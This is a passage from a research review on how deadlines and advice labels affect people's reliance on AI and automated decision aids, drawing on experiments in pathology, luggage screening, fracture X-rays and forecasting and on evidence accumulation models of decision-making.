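When the advice appeared with the puzzle, time pressure raised overreliance, the adoption of bad recommendations, by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). But the AI was right often enough that accuracy fell by only 3 points, compared with 15 for people who had no AI. Judged by accuracy, relying on the AI was a sensible response to time pressure. It would have been a poor one if the AI had been wrong more often or if its mistakes had had worse consequences.

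In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on in alternate shifts. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.13). But after a timed shift, people kept up the pace in later shifts without timers, so experiments that put the same people through both conditions may understate the effect of a deadline.

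The pathology study, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, also tested the same people with and without time pressure, and still found a small increase in alignment with the AI. Its 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, worked with tissue samples professionally. They estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction on the screen. Half the images had a ten-second countdown, based on the average time of the fastest person in a pilot test. The image blurred after three quarters of the countdown, but participants could still enter an estimate after it ended. Average alignment with the AI rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it (one-sided test, p = 0.005).

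This increase is hard to interpret because of how the researchers calculated alignment. They divided the distance between a pathologist's two estimates by that distance plus the remaining distance to the AI's prediction. Suppose a pathologist estimates 40% in the first round, would have said 50% two weeks later anyway, and now sees an AI prediction of 60%. An answer of 50% then scores 0.5, even though the advice had no influence. Each pathologist also began both rounds with the same images under the same timing condition, so in the time-pressure condition the first estimates were timed too. If people's estimates vary more when they hurry, the score would rise under time pressure without any change in deference.

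The researchers had expected a deadline to strengthen the pathologists' confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice that supports what one already thinks. In cases where a pathologist and the AI had erred in the same direction, they measured how strongly the final estimate's closeness to the advice depended on how near the advice was to the pathologist's first estimate. The coefficient was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, so hurried pathologists were, if anything, slightly less inclined to favor advice close to their own estimates. Their average confidence hardly changed (3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, on a five-point scale), so uncertainty, which accompanied switching in the face-matching task, doesn't obviously explain the result here.

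### Deadlines that did not increase reliance

Psychologists studied this question with simple detection aids well before current AI. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants searched for targets in a simulated drone task. People under time pressure depended more on the aid than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations, and this improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result from Rice and Keller in 2009. Operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone, while hurried operators tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

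In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) found no sign that a tight deadline improves luggage screening by stopping people from second-guessing a good machine. Their participants inspected X-rays for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, some alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before the participant's own inspection in one experiment and afterward in the other. Less time did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

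In a later luggage study, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey looked for greater dependence on the aid under time pressure and did not find it. Time pressure made participants less ready to report a prohibited item, while the aid, which mostly erred by raising false alarms, made them more ready to report one. The two effects did not interact on any of the study's measures, so participants under more pressure did not respond to the aid any differently.

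Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey suggest two reasons for the difference from the older results. The earlier experimenters set much tighter time limits, which may have left participants with no choice but to depend on the aid. Participants also had good reason not to depend on the luggage aid, because it was right only 85% of the time on a task that wasn't very difficult, and they were more accurate without it.

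The same reasoning may explain much of the variation between studies. A deadline makes people's own answers worse without affecting the machine's, and people may follow the machine more only once that difference is large enough to notice. In the face-matching task, the system was right 92.3% of the time and people alone about 65%, so almost anyone with a poor view of the faces would gain by following it. In the luggage task, people with a little less time could still make useful judgments of their own. None of these studies tested the idea by varying both time pressure and the machine's accuracy over a wide range in the same task.

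Asking a machine for help more often does not necessarily mean accepting more of its recommendations. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants plan simulated missile strikes by matching missiles to missions, and tightened the time requirements toward the end. Participants used the automated planner significantly more often under pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. A count of help requests could therefore suggest a growing dependence that does not show up in people's strategies.

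### Pressure from the clock and pressure from money

A deadline could make people worse at using advice without making them follow it more. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft asked participants to assign uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation. Participants made each decision after either 25 or 12 seconds. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Accuracy falls when participants accept bad recommendations or reject good ones, so lower accuracy alone doesn't show that they trusted the advice too much.

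Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, studied financial pressure, with no time limit. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's prediction, and judged again. The study separately measured how often people switched to correct advice when their first answer was wrong and how often they kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. Someone who follows the AI more in every case will improve on the first measure and get worse on the second.

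Some participants received fixed pay. Others lost part of a potential bonus for each wrong answer, 80 cents out of $2 on high-stakes reviews and 10 cents out of $1 on low-stakes ones. Haduong and Smith conclude that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high.

The favorable result was weak evidence even about the effect of money. In the initial experiment of 85 participants, those facing high stakes switched to correct advice more often than those on fixed pay. The effect size was 0.023, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone in one group scored above everyone in the other. On low-stakes reviews, people who could lose money were worse than the fixed-pay group at resisting wrong advice. Overall accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

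High stakes do not seem to have made people rush. Participants considered the advice for an average of 69 seconds on high-stakes reviews and 63 seconds on low-stakes ones, but the times varied so widely that the difference was not significant.

People who fear losing money can slow down, but people with a deadline can't, so these results are a poor guide to how deadlines affect reliance on advice. Haduong and Smith suggest that time pressure and financial pressure together might improve people's use of advice more than either alone, but they did not test the combination.

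### Where in the decision the time runs short

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that people were less likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had less time to make a final decision after seeing it. The study also examined the time people had to observe a problem before giving their first answer, and the effect of that time depended on the task. Participants tended to stick with their first answers.

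This looks like a contradiction of the other results, but a shortage of time may have different effects at different points in a decision.

When people have little time to look at a problem, their first answers are worse, so they have good reason to follow advice. Participants in the face-matching experiment, for example, had two seconds to look at the faces and unlimited time to answer.

People who are short of time may take in a recommendation but not the reasons for it. They would then find it harder to tell good advice from bad, and would more often follow bad advice and reject good advice. The people assigning vehicles did use advice less accurately under time pressure, but that overall result doesn't show whether both kinds of mistake increased.

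People short of time may be more likely to stick with whichever answer they already have when they make a final decision. Swaroop and colleagues describe an AI's recommendation as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust, and note that hurried people may stop adjusting too early. If the recommendation is on the screen from the beginning, the anchor is the machine's answer, and a deadline could increase reliance on it. But a deadline could reduce reliance on the machine if people have already committed to their own answer, because that answer may become the anchor and they need time to move away from it.

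| Where the pressure falls | Study | Change in reliance under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Looking, with unlimited time to answer | Hua and colleagues | Changed answers rose from 14.8% to 17.7% of pairs |
| Looking, before a first answer | Cao and colleagues | Depended on the task |
| Whole decision, advice visible from the start | Swaroop and colleagues | Overreliance rose from 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Whole decision, advice visible from the start | *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* | Alignment rose from 0.49 to 0.55 |
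| Whole decision, advice after a first answer | Swaroop and colleagues | Overreliance rose from 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Final decision, after a first answer | Cao and colleagues | Following the AI became less likely |

The largest increase in the table comes from a design where the machine's answer was available first, and the only decrease comes from one where people had already given their own answer. Overreliance rose only a little where the timers covered both the first answer and the response to the advice, possibly because the opposing effects partly canceled out.

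This explanation came after the results, though, and one result fits it poorly. If rushed looking reliably made people rely more on the machine, Cao and colleagues should have found that effect in every task, but they did not. The measures also differ. Overreliance counts only cases where people followed wrong or second-best advice, while changed answers and alignment also include cases where they followed good advice. A convincing test would keep the task and the measure fixed and shorten each phase in turn, treating reading the advice as a separate phase.

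An emergency doctor who has ten seconds to read a wrist image with the AI's word "fracture" beside it doesn't fit neatly into any one study design. The case resembles the designs where hurried people relied on the machine more, because the advice is there from the start. But a doctor who looks at the wrist first and notices the word afterward already has an answer to defend. The same deadline could therefore have different effects at two hospitals using the same AI, depending on where and when the recommendation appears on the screen.

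### Remedies and what they cost in time

The best-supported way to limit overreliance under a deadline is to ask people to answer before they see the advice. In the alien puzzles, hurried participants who answered first adopted 44% of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations, compared with 59% for those who saw the advice with the puzzle (p = 0.04). Without timers, the figures were 36% and 41%, too close to count as a difference.

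There is only weak evidence that answering before seeing the advice reduces the effect of the deadline itself. Timers raised overreliance by 0.18 when the advice was shown at the start and by 0.08 when it was shown later. The difference of 0.10 could easily be due to chance, because the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.09 for it. There is better evidence that hurried people who answer first accept bad advice less often than those who don't.

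In luggage screening, the effect of time pressure also depended on when the advice came. Rieger and Manzey found that when the aid gave its advice before people inspected the luggage themselves, time pressure harmed performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterward, time pressure harmed only the people working without an aid. They conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure only if its advice follows the person's own assessment.

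Hurried participants in the alien experiment took 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered before seeing the advice and 41 seconds when the advice was there from the start. At those speeds, a person could finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes by answering first and about 29 with the advice shown immediately. Accuracy was almost the same (0.76 and 0.74), so answering first would earn about 17 points in total and seeing the advice immediately would earn about 22. For a long queue of low-stakes decisions, showing the advice immediately is the better choice despite the extra overreliance. If a few bad recommendations could do serious harm, the additional 14 seconds per decision might be worthwhile.

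Answering before seeing the advice can also make people too attached to their own answers. Swaroop and colleagues mention earlier research in which experts appeared to pay less attention to a recommendation once they had put effort into an unaided decision. Participants in Cao and colleagues' study also tended to keep their first answers, especially when they had little time for the final one. If a hospital makes doctors commit to a diagnosis and then gives them three seconds to consider the AI's view, it may prevent overreliance only by leading them to disregard the AI even when it is right.

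Showing how the machine reached its recommendation generally helps, but it has not removed the effect of a deadline. In the vehicle task, Tatasciore and Loft found that when the system's reasoning was more transparent, participants used the advice more accurately, trusted the system more, and found it easier to use. But cutting the time limit from 25 to 12 seconds still did harm at the higher level of transparency. People have to process an explanation before it can help them, and a deadline leaves less time to do so.

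Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. In a second experiment, Haduong and Smith highlighted the words in each hotel review that most influenced the AI's prediction. Among the 76 participants, those who could lose money on low-stakes reviews were worse at resisting wrong advice than those on fixed pay (p = 0.009), though this effect too was tiny. Some of the highlights made little sense. For example, the word "is" counted as a sign that a review was genuine. The experiment had no time limit, so it didn't test the effect of deadlines, but if people with unlimited time can find such highlights convincing, a deadline seems unlikely to make them more critical.

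The kind of explanation probably matters. In the alien puzzles, the AI explained its recommended medicine by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it, and participants could check this explanation against the rules on the screen. A highlighted word in a hotel review gives people nothing comparable to check. But both versions of the alien task included the explanation, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed or whether hurried participants checked it.

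Another possible remedy is to show advice only some of the time, so that people keep practicing on their own. In the main alien experiment, one group received a random mixture of puzzles with no advice, advice at the start and advice after a first answer. Without timers, this group overrelied on advice shown at the start more than people who always had it (p = 0.001), which Swaroop and colleagues call a scarcity effect. The effect disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because the timers had already increased everyone's overreliance. The mixture did not clearly reduce accuracy in that experiment, but in the earlier one the mixed group was the least accurate of the three groups with AI when working with timers, at 0.65.

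Designers could instead reserve the slower arrangement, in which advice comes after a first answer, for the people and problems that need it. Participants' overreliance in the first half of the alien session predicted their overreliance in the second half, both with and without timers, so a system could in principle use a few early decisions to identify the people most likely to accept bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues split the mixed group in two by overreliance and compared results on hard puzzles under time pressure. Among those who overrelied more, accuracy was 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when it came after a first answer. The others were about equally accurate either way, but faster when the advice came with the puzzle. The researchers made these comparisons after the fact and did not test a system that adapts to each person during use.

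## How a deadline changes the decision to accept or reject advice

When people judged X-rays with advice, they took slightly longer to accept or reject it if it was labeled as AI rather than human, apparently because they wanted more evidence before committing. A short enough deadline could remove this caution, and people would then treat the two sources alike rather than favoring the AI. This prediction is an inference from evidence accumulation models, which psychologists use to explain how people make quick decisions, based on their choices and response times.

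### How the models work

Suppose the emergency doctor sees the wrist image and the word "fracture" together, and must press one key to agree or another to disagree. Looking at the image supplies evidence for one answer or the other, and some of it is misleading. In an evidence accumulation model, evidence builds up until there is enough for one of the answers, and the doctor then presses that key. The models have four main parts:

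- The accumulation rate is how quickly evidence builds up for an answer. A clear break in the bone gives a high rate for agreeing with "fracture". A label could change the rate if the doctor treated the advice as evidence in itself and gave more credit to one source.
- The decision threshold is the amount of evidence a person gathers before committing. A doctor who is wary of AI might want more evidence before either accepting or rejecting its advice.
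- The starting point is how close a person is to an answer before looking at the evidence. A doctor who expects advice to be right starts closer to "agree".
- Non-decision time covers everything else, such as taking in the image and pressing the key.

The two main families of models are race models and diffusion models. In a race model, each answer has its own running total of evidence, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the choice. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, describe a common version called the linear ballistic accumulator, in which each total rises in a straight line but the rate and starting point vary randomly from one decision to the next. A diffusion model has a single total that fluctuates between two thresholds, so evidence for agreeing is also evidence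 against disagreeing.

Researchers need response times because different causes can produce the same choices. For example, a doctor might make more mistakes with one adviser than with another because of a lower threshold or poorer evidence. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* (2016) explains that a lower threshold makes answers faster and less accurate, while a rate near zero makes them slow and little better than guesses. Quick mistakes suggest a low threshold, and slow ones suggest poor evidence. A starting point closer to "agree" makes the doctor agree more often and more quickly, but take longer to disagree. Researchers estimate all the parts together by finding the values that best reproduce both the choices and the spread of response times.

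### More caution toward AI advice

Van Maanen and colleagues used this approach in two online experiments, each with 46 participants in the final sample. Participants saw X-rays of arms, hands, legs and feet, half of which showed a fracture. A line above each image gave advice, such as "AI: Fractured" or "Other participants: Not fractured", and participants pressed a key to agree or disagree. In the second experiment, the human advice was labeled "Radiologists" instead. Everyone judged the same 196 images twice, once with each label. The advice was right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

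In two experiments by Van Maanen and colleagues, participants responded faster to human-labeled advice than to AI-labeled advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first and 47 milliseconds in the second. The label had much less effect on what they decided. In the first experiment, they agreed with 82% of correct advice and 26% of incorrect advice, with no detectable difference between the labels. In the second, they agreed more with radiologist-labeled advice than with AI-labeled advice only when the advice correctly said that there was no fracture (92% against 88%). The researchers call the slower responses algorithm aversion, but people can respond more slowly to AI-labeled advice and still follow it just as often.

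To find the source of the delay, the team fitted eight versions of the linear ballistic accumulator to data from the first experiment. In the version that best balanced accuracy and simplicity, the threshold depended on the label but the accumulation rate did not. In the best version for the second experiment, both could vary with the label, but the estimated rates for AI and human advice were almost identical. The table gives the estimated probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice than for human advice. A value of 50% would mean that either threshold was equally likely to be the higher one.

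| Advice and response | AI compared with other participants | AI compared with radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, agree | 99% | 82% |
| Correct advice, disagree | 82% | 31% |
| Incorrect advice, agree | 94% | 70% |
| Incorrect advice, disagree | 93% | 83% |

The first experiment provides fairly good evidence for a higher AI threshold, and the second provides much weaker evidence. The second also gives no sign that comparing AI with experts made people more cautious about AI, which the researchers had expected it to do.

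The estimates can be converted into time. In this model, the time a running total needs to cover some distance is the distance divided by the rate. For people agreeing with correct advice in the first experiment, the estimated distance to the threshold was 3.90 for AI and 3.51 for other participants, and the rate was 4.01 per second:

extra time = (3.90 − 3.51) / 4.01 ≈ 0.097 seconds

That is 97 milliseconds, close to the observed difference of 90. Only the difference between the two distances is useful here, because total decision time also depends on how the model treats the starting point.

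The same calculation gives a delay of about 41 milliseconds for the second experiment, where the observed delay was 47. It is less accurate for people who rejected incorrect advice in the first experiment. It gives only 35 milliseconds for them, although the analysis of response times found no sign that the label mattered less when the advice was wrong. A higher threshold is therefore a reasonable but approximate explanation of the delay.

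Van Maanen and colleagues suggest that people may be less sure how accurate AI advice is, or may think that it is more valuable and that they would therefore lose more by ignoring it. They did not test either explanation.

The labels may also not have worked as intended. The researchers did not check whether participants believed them, although they report that up to 95% of people believed the cover stories in similar studies. The radiologist label may have been especially hard to believe, because the supposed experts were wrong 40% of the time even though the fractures came from the easiest images available. In the first experiment, a coding error also made the human advice slightly more accurate than the AI advice (67% against 64%), which could have given attentive participants a small reason to be more careful with the AI.

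### The lean toward agreeing

Participants also seemed to need less evidence to agree with advice than to disagree with it, whichever label it had. Van Maanen and colleagues interpret this as a prior lean toward agreeing, which would make sense because most of the advice was right. They found no indication that the lean differed between AI and human advice, and they estimate that it was 5 to 30 times larger than the effect of the label. For example, when incorrect advice was labeled as coming from "other participants", the distance to the threshold, which represents the evidence needed, was 2.58 for agreeing and 4.43 for disagreeing, a difference of 1.85. Changing the label to AI increased the distance for agreeing by only 0.26.

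But the size of the lean toward agreeing is doubtful, because it appears clearly only when the advice was wrong. When human-labeled advice was correct in the first experiment, agreeing and disagreeing took nearly the same amount of evidence (3.51 and 3.68). In the second experiment, agreeing with correct advice from radiologists took more evidence than disagreeing with it (4.18 against 3.13). People can't know whether advice is correct before they look at the image, so any lean they start with should be the same in both cases. The estimates may reflect some other difference between the two kinds of trial. Van Maanen and colleagues note that thresholds are hard to estimate when people are very accurate, as they were when the advice was correct.

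If people do lean toward agreeing with advice, that bias should affect their decisions more when they are in a hurry. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, found a similar pattern in a study of generosity. They asked 102 people to make 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger. Some choices had a two-second limit, some required a ten-second wait, and the rest had no time limit. The two-second limit made generally selfish people more selfish and generally generous people more generous.

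Chen and Krajbich then simulated the choices with a diffusion model, in which a person adds up evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds. When the simulated people started without favoring either choice, halving the distance between the thresholds moved their choices toward 50–50, because they were deciding on less evidence. When they started closer to their usual choice, halving the distance made their choices more extreme, because the total had less distance to cover and so the starting point had more influence.

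*Urgency Promotes Affective Disengagement* (2020) reports a similar pattern in a different task. People chose between abstract images after seeing a cue, such as a face or a picture of food, and the cues affected their choices only under a deadline. The researchers interpret this as a shift in the starting point that mattered only when people were rushed. Neither study involved advice, so both support the mechanism without showing how strongly it affects deference.

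### What lower thresholds do to agreement

There is good evidence that people lower their decision thresholds when asked to hurry. In *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia* (2022), instructions to be fast rather than accurate lowered thresholds, with no detectable effect on accumulation rates. In *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, Thomas, Scerif and colleagues (2026) found the same in 100 children, half of them autistic, who judged which way dots were moving. The children also had shorter non-decision times when trying to be fast.

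Time pressure may change more than thresholds. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (2022) found both lower thresholds and higher accumulation rates under time pressure. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* (2014), emphasizing speed lowered thresholds throughout training but affected accumulation rates only at the beginning. *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited* (2023) describes a continuing debate about whether these other changes are real or come from simplifications in the models.

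The effect of lower thresholds on agreement is easiest to see in a diffusion model. Suppose that the "agree" and "disagree" thresholds are each a distance *h* from a neutral point, and that a person starts a distance *s* toward agreeing. The probability of agreeing is then:

P(agree) = (1 − e^(−k(h + s))) / (1 − e^(−2kh))

Here *k* is the strength of the evidence from the image relative to the noise. It is positive when the image supports the advice and negative when the image contradicts it. If the image is useless, *k* is practically zero and the formula reduces to 1/2 + *s*/(2*h*). With a threshold *h* of 10 and a lean *s* of 2, a person agrees with 60% of the advice. If a deadline cuts the threshold to 5 and the lean stays the same, the person agrees with 70%.

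The table applies the formula to a hypothetical person who has a lean of 2 toward agreeing with any adviser but a higher threshold for AI advice than for human advice. The evidence strength is 0.1 when the advice is correct and −0.1 when it is wrong. These values are made up to show the pattern and are not estimates from the X-ray experiments.

| Situation | Threshold (human, AI) | Agrees with correct advice (human, AI) | Agrees with wrong advice (human, AI) |
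|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 10, 12 | 81%, 83% | 36%, 30% |
| Deadline, both fall to the same floor | 5, 5 | 80%, 80% | 59%, 59% |
| Deadline, both are halved | 5, 6 | 80%, 79% | 59%, 53% |
| Deadline, both fall by 5 | 5, 7 | 80%, 79% | 59%, 48% |

The deadline hardly changes how often people agree with correct human advice. They gather less evidence, which makes them more likely to reject the advice by mistake, but their lean toward agreeing offsets this. When the advice is wrong, the lean and the lack of evidence both make agreement more likely, and it rises from 36% to 59%. If 65% of the advice is correct, overall agreement with human advice rises from about 65% to 72%. A deadline can therefore make people accept much more bad advice without changing how much they trust the adviser.

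If the deadline lowers both thresholds to the same floor, the extra caution toward AI disappears. Agreement with wrong advice then rises by 29 percentage points for AI advice and 23 points for human advice, so the deadline increases deference to AI more. But people under the deadline still don't follow AI advice more often than human advice. An experimenter who reported only the interaction might conclude that time pressure makes people favor machines, when it had only stopped them from being more careful with machines. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would also have to report how often people under the deadline followed advice with each label.

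The prediction depends on both thresholds falling to a common floor. If the deadline instead halves both thresholds, the label gap for wrong advice stays at about 6 points in the human's favor, and if it lowers both by the same amount, the gap grows to 11 points. Predicting the label gap therefore requires knowing how far each threshold falls, not just that both fall.

### Whether the thresholds reach a common floor

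As a deadline approaches, the evidence people require before deciding whether to accept advice might fall to the same minimum for human and AI advice, partly because the deadline is the same for both. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* that people who want to earn the most for correct answers should require less evidence as a deadline approaches, since a late answer earns nothing. How soon they should start lowering this threshold depends on how long they have and how well they can judge the time. People who follow this strategy should have little extra caution toward AI advice left by the deadline, even if they began with a higher threshold for it.

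Tasks without advice provide similar evidence. *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* (2016) analyzed experiments in which people had 1.5 seconds to judge the direction of moving dots. In one experiment, they were more accurate on easy trials than on hard ones at almost every response time. But answers given at the deadline were close to chance, at 52% for easy trials and 46% for hard ones. By then, people seem to have been willing to answer with almost no evidence.

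That supports a common floor at the last moment, but people can answer well before a deadline, while their thresholds for different advisers still differ. If a doctor can judge a wrist image in two seconds, a ten-second limit may not reduce any extra caution. The X-ray experiments also suggest that mild pressure isn't enough to remove that caution. Participants who took too long saw a message telling them to respond faster, after a delay that varied unpredictably from trial to trial, yet the difference between AI and human advice still appeared. Because everyone received these messages, the experiments can't show whether the difference would have been larger with more time.

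A direct test would vary both the label and the time limit, and check whether the extra threshold for AI shrinks toward zero as the limit gets shorter. This is difficult because strict limits distort the response times used to fit the models, which is why Chen and Krajbich fitted their model only to choices people made without a time limit. A deadline might also change the starting point, where van Rossum found most of the influence of advice in the thesis experiment that varied both label and time.

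This mechanism may make little practical difference to most decisions. In the first X-ray experiment, the extra caution slowed people by less than a tenth of a second and did not detectably change how often they agreed with the AI. However, van Maanen and colleagues point out that small shifts can add up over the many medical decisions made every day.

### When the label changes the evidence

Some preferences for AI or human advice seem to come from the rate at which evidence accumulates instead of the threshold. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, asked 102 Colombian students whether they would rather consult an AI or a person in 30 hypothetical situations. On factual questions, evidence accumulated quickly in favor of the AI, at an average rate of −1.26 (negative values favor AI). On social questions, evidence favored the person, at an average rate of 0.70.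 The starting point was close to neutral.

If a preference comes from the rate at which people accumulate evidence, lower decision thresholds alone should weaken it, because the stronger evidence has less time to build up. Hurried students would then choose the AI less consistently on factual questions, as would hurried doctors who favored it for this reason. The claim about deadlines predicts the opposite. However, the students chose whom to consult and received no advice, so their results may not carry over to decisions about accepting it. They also answered by moving a slider and had no deadline.

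Whether people treat a machine's advice as evidence may depend on how accurate the machine is. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in an air traffic control task. People accumulated evidence directly from the more reliable aid's advice. They mostly did not do so with the less reliable aid, though it could still influence their decisions. The 2026 guide by Strickland and colleagues describes a related pattern in earlier work, where advice from an aid that is no better than its user mainly slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. People begin to count the advice as evidence for the aid's own answer when the aid is more reliable than they are.

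The advice in the X-ray experiments was right only 60–67% of the time, often on easy images, so participants had little reason to treat it as strong evidence under either label. A deadline could work differently with a much better adviser. A doctor can read the word "fracture" almost immediately but needs longer to examine the bone, so when time is short, advice the doctor treats as evidence could make up more of the doctor's total evidence. If the doctor also believed that the AI was more reliable than the human expert, the deadline could produce a real preference for the AI, but none of these experiments tested this.

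## What people assume about a machine when they cannot check it

When people can't examine a piece of advice, they may judge it by who they think produced it. If they assume that machines are accurate at the task, they will give more weight to advice labeled as a machine's. A deadline could strengthen that preference by leaving them little other basis for judging the advice. Under the threshold account, by contrast, a deadline only removes people's extra caution toward AI. Evidence supports parts of the assumed-accuracy explanation, but most of it comes from experiments without a deadline.

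### From the label to deference

The explanation is that people infer from the label how accurate the advice is likely to be, and defer accordingly. For example, an emergency doctor who believes that fracture-detection software is usually right has a reason to accept an "AI" reading of "fracture" on a wrist X-ray without finding the break, even though the label gives no information about that particular wrist. This belief matters more when the doctor has less time to examine the bone.

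As a deadline lowers people's confidence in their own judgment, a gap can open between how they treat advice labeled as AI and the same advice labeled as human, and then close again. Suppose a doctor assumes that an AI is right 80% of the time and a human expert 70%, and that their mistakes are independent of the doctor's own. If the doctor is 90% sure that a bone is intact, they should reject advice that it is fractured under either label. At 75%, they should accept the advice from the AI but not from the expert, and at 60% they should accept it from both.

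### Do people assume that machines are more accurate?

Many people assume that forecasting is easier for an algorithm than for a person. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) asked 486 people to imagine working as sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm. About 79% of those asked about an algorithm thought predicting sales was easy for it, while 81% of those asked about a human thought it was difficult. Participants also rated the algorithm's forecasts as more accurate than the human's (4.80 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale), although they knew nothing about either adviser's record.

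*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) examines how confident people think an adviser is. In most of its seven experiments, participants watched a supposed person or machine make a series of decisions, such as which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. They then rated how confident the decision-maker seemed, from 0 to 100. The supposed person and the supposed machine behaved in the same way, so any difference in the ratings came from what participants believed about them.

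| Decision | Machine described as | Confidence, machine | Confidence, person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, human-like behavior | Robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding a pattern, machine-like behavior | Robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding a pattern, machine-like behavior | Computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the country with more (or fewer) people | Computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

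Participants rated the machine as more confident, competent and trustworthy than the person in factual tasks. When the task was to read emotions, they did not think the machine was more confident, and the ratings for competence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly. Participants who had first watched a person make some surprising choices in the emotion task gave the machine higher ratings, which suggests that people judge the two relative to each other.

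Another experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause the difference in how confident machines and people seem. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The algorithms then became equally accurate, but participants still rated the previously better one as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). This is good evidence that an adviser's reputation affects how people see its later decisions. However, the gap was smaller than most of the gaps between machines and people, so beliefs about accuracy may not fully explain them.

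The evidence that these beliefs increase deference is weaker. In the advice-taking experiment, 52 people chose an image, saw the choice of "another participant" or "a computer algorithm", and could then change their answer. Colombatto and Fleming report that participants changed their answers more often after the algorithm's advice, but the published figures are inconsistent. Participants changed 29.5% of the answers that the advice contradicted, yet the averages for the algorithm and the person (1.87 and 0.45, presumably in log odds) correspond to about 87% and 61%. Those percentages would make more sense as the share of answers that participants kept, which would mean the label had the opposite effect. Still, participants found the algorithm more trustworthy, and people who gave higher trust ratings took more advice. The data are public, so a reanalysis could probably settle the question.

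In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, participants relied more on an AI's advice when they did not know its accuracy. If the AI was worse than they expected on average, following it made them less accurate than they had been on their own. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy avoided this drop by relying on it less. The experiment compared only AI advisers of different quality, so it can't show whether people would have relied as much on a human whose accuracy they did not know.

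### Harder questions and the label gap

If people rely on the label when their own judgment is poor, the label should matter more on difficult questions. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments that tested this with 1,500 people in total. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and estimated again. The advice was labeled as coming either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people, but the suggested estimate was the same under both labels.

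In all three experiments, the gap in the algorithm's favor was larger on hard photographs than on easy ones, by 0.036, 0.038 and 0.037 in weight of advice. Each difference was only just statistically significant, with p-values between 0.028 and 0.037. The three results are more convincing together, and combining their published intervals gives a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.06 for the difference. In the experiment where each participant received advice under both labels, there was no clear gap on easy photographs.

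The increase in the gap is small compared with the general effect of difficulty. In the initial experiment, participants gave about 0.13 more weight to advice labeled as the crowd's when the photographs were hard than when they were easy. Most of the extra deference on hard questions therefore did not come from the machine label. Earlier studies also disagree. Logg and colleagues found no effect of difficulty on algorithm appreciation, and Bogert and colleagues cite another study in which people relied less on algorithms as the task got harder.

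Participants discounted bad advice, slightly more so when it came from the algorithm. In one experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this advice 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and more than 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm, so they could evidently tell that some of the numbers were implausible. A deadline that kept people from noticing bad numbers could therefore increase reliance on the algorithm more than on the crowd, although the experiments did not test this.

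We may not be able to learn much about deadlines from experiments on difficulty. Both difficulty and deadlines make people less sure of their own answers, but participants took longer over the hard photographs, while a deadline gives people less time. Someone with a hard question and plenty of time can still compare the advice with the photograph, so these experiments may underestimate the effect of a deadline.

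People could also overestimate the machine. A crowded photograph is hard for the other 5,000 people too, so participants might reasonably expect the crowd's average to get worse while the algorithm's count stays accurate. A deadline for the person receiving the advice doesn't make the advisers any worse, so if the gap grew because participants lost faith in the crowd rather than in themselves, there would be no reason to expect the same result under time pressure.

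### The word-association study

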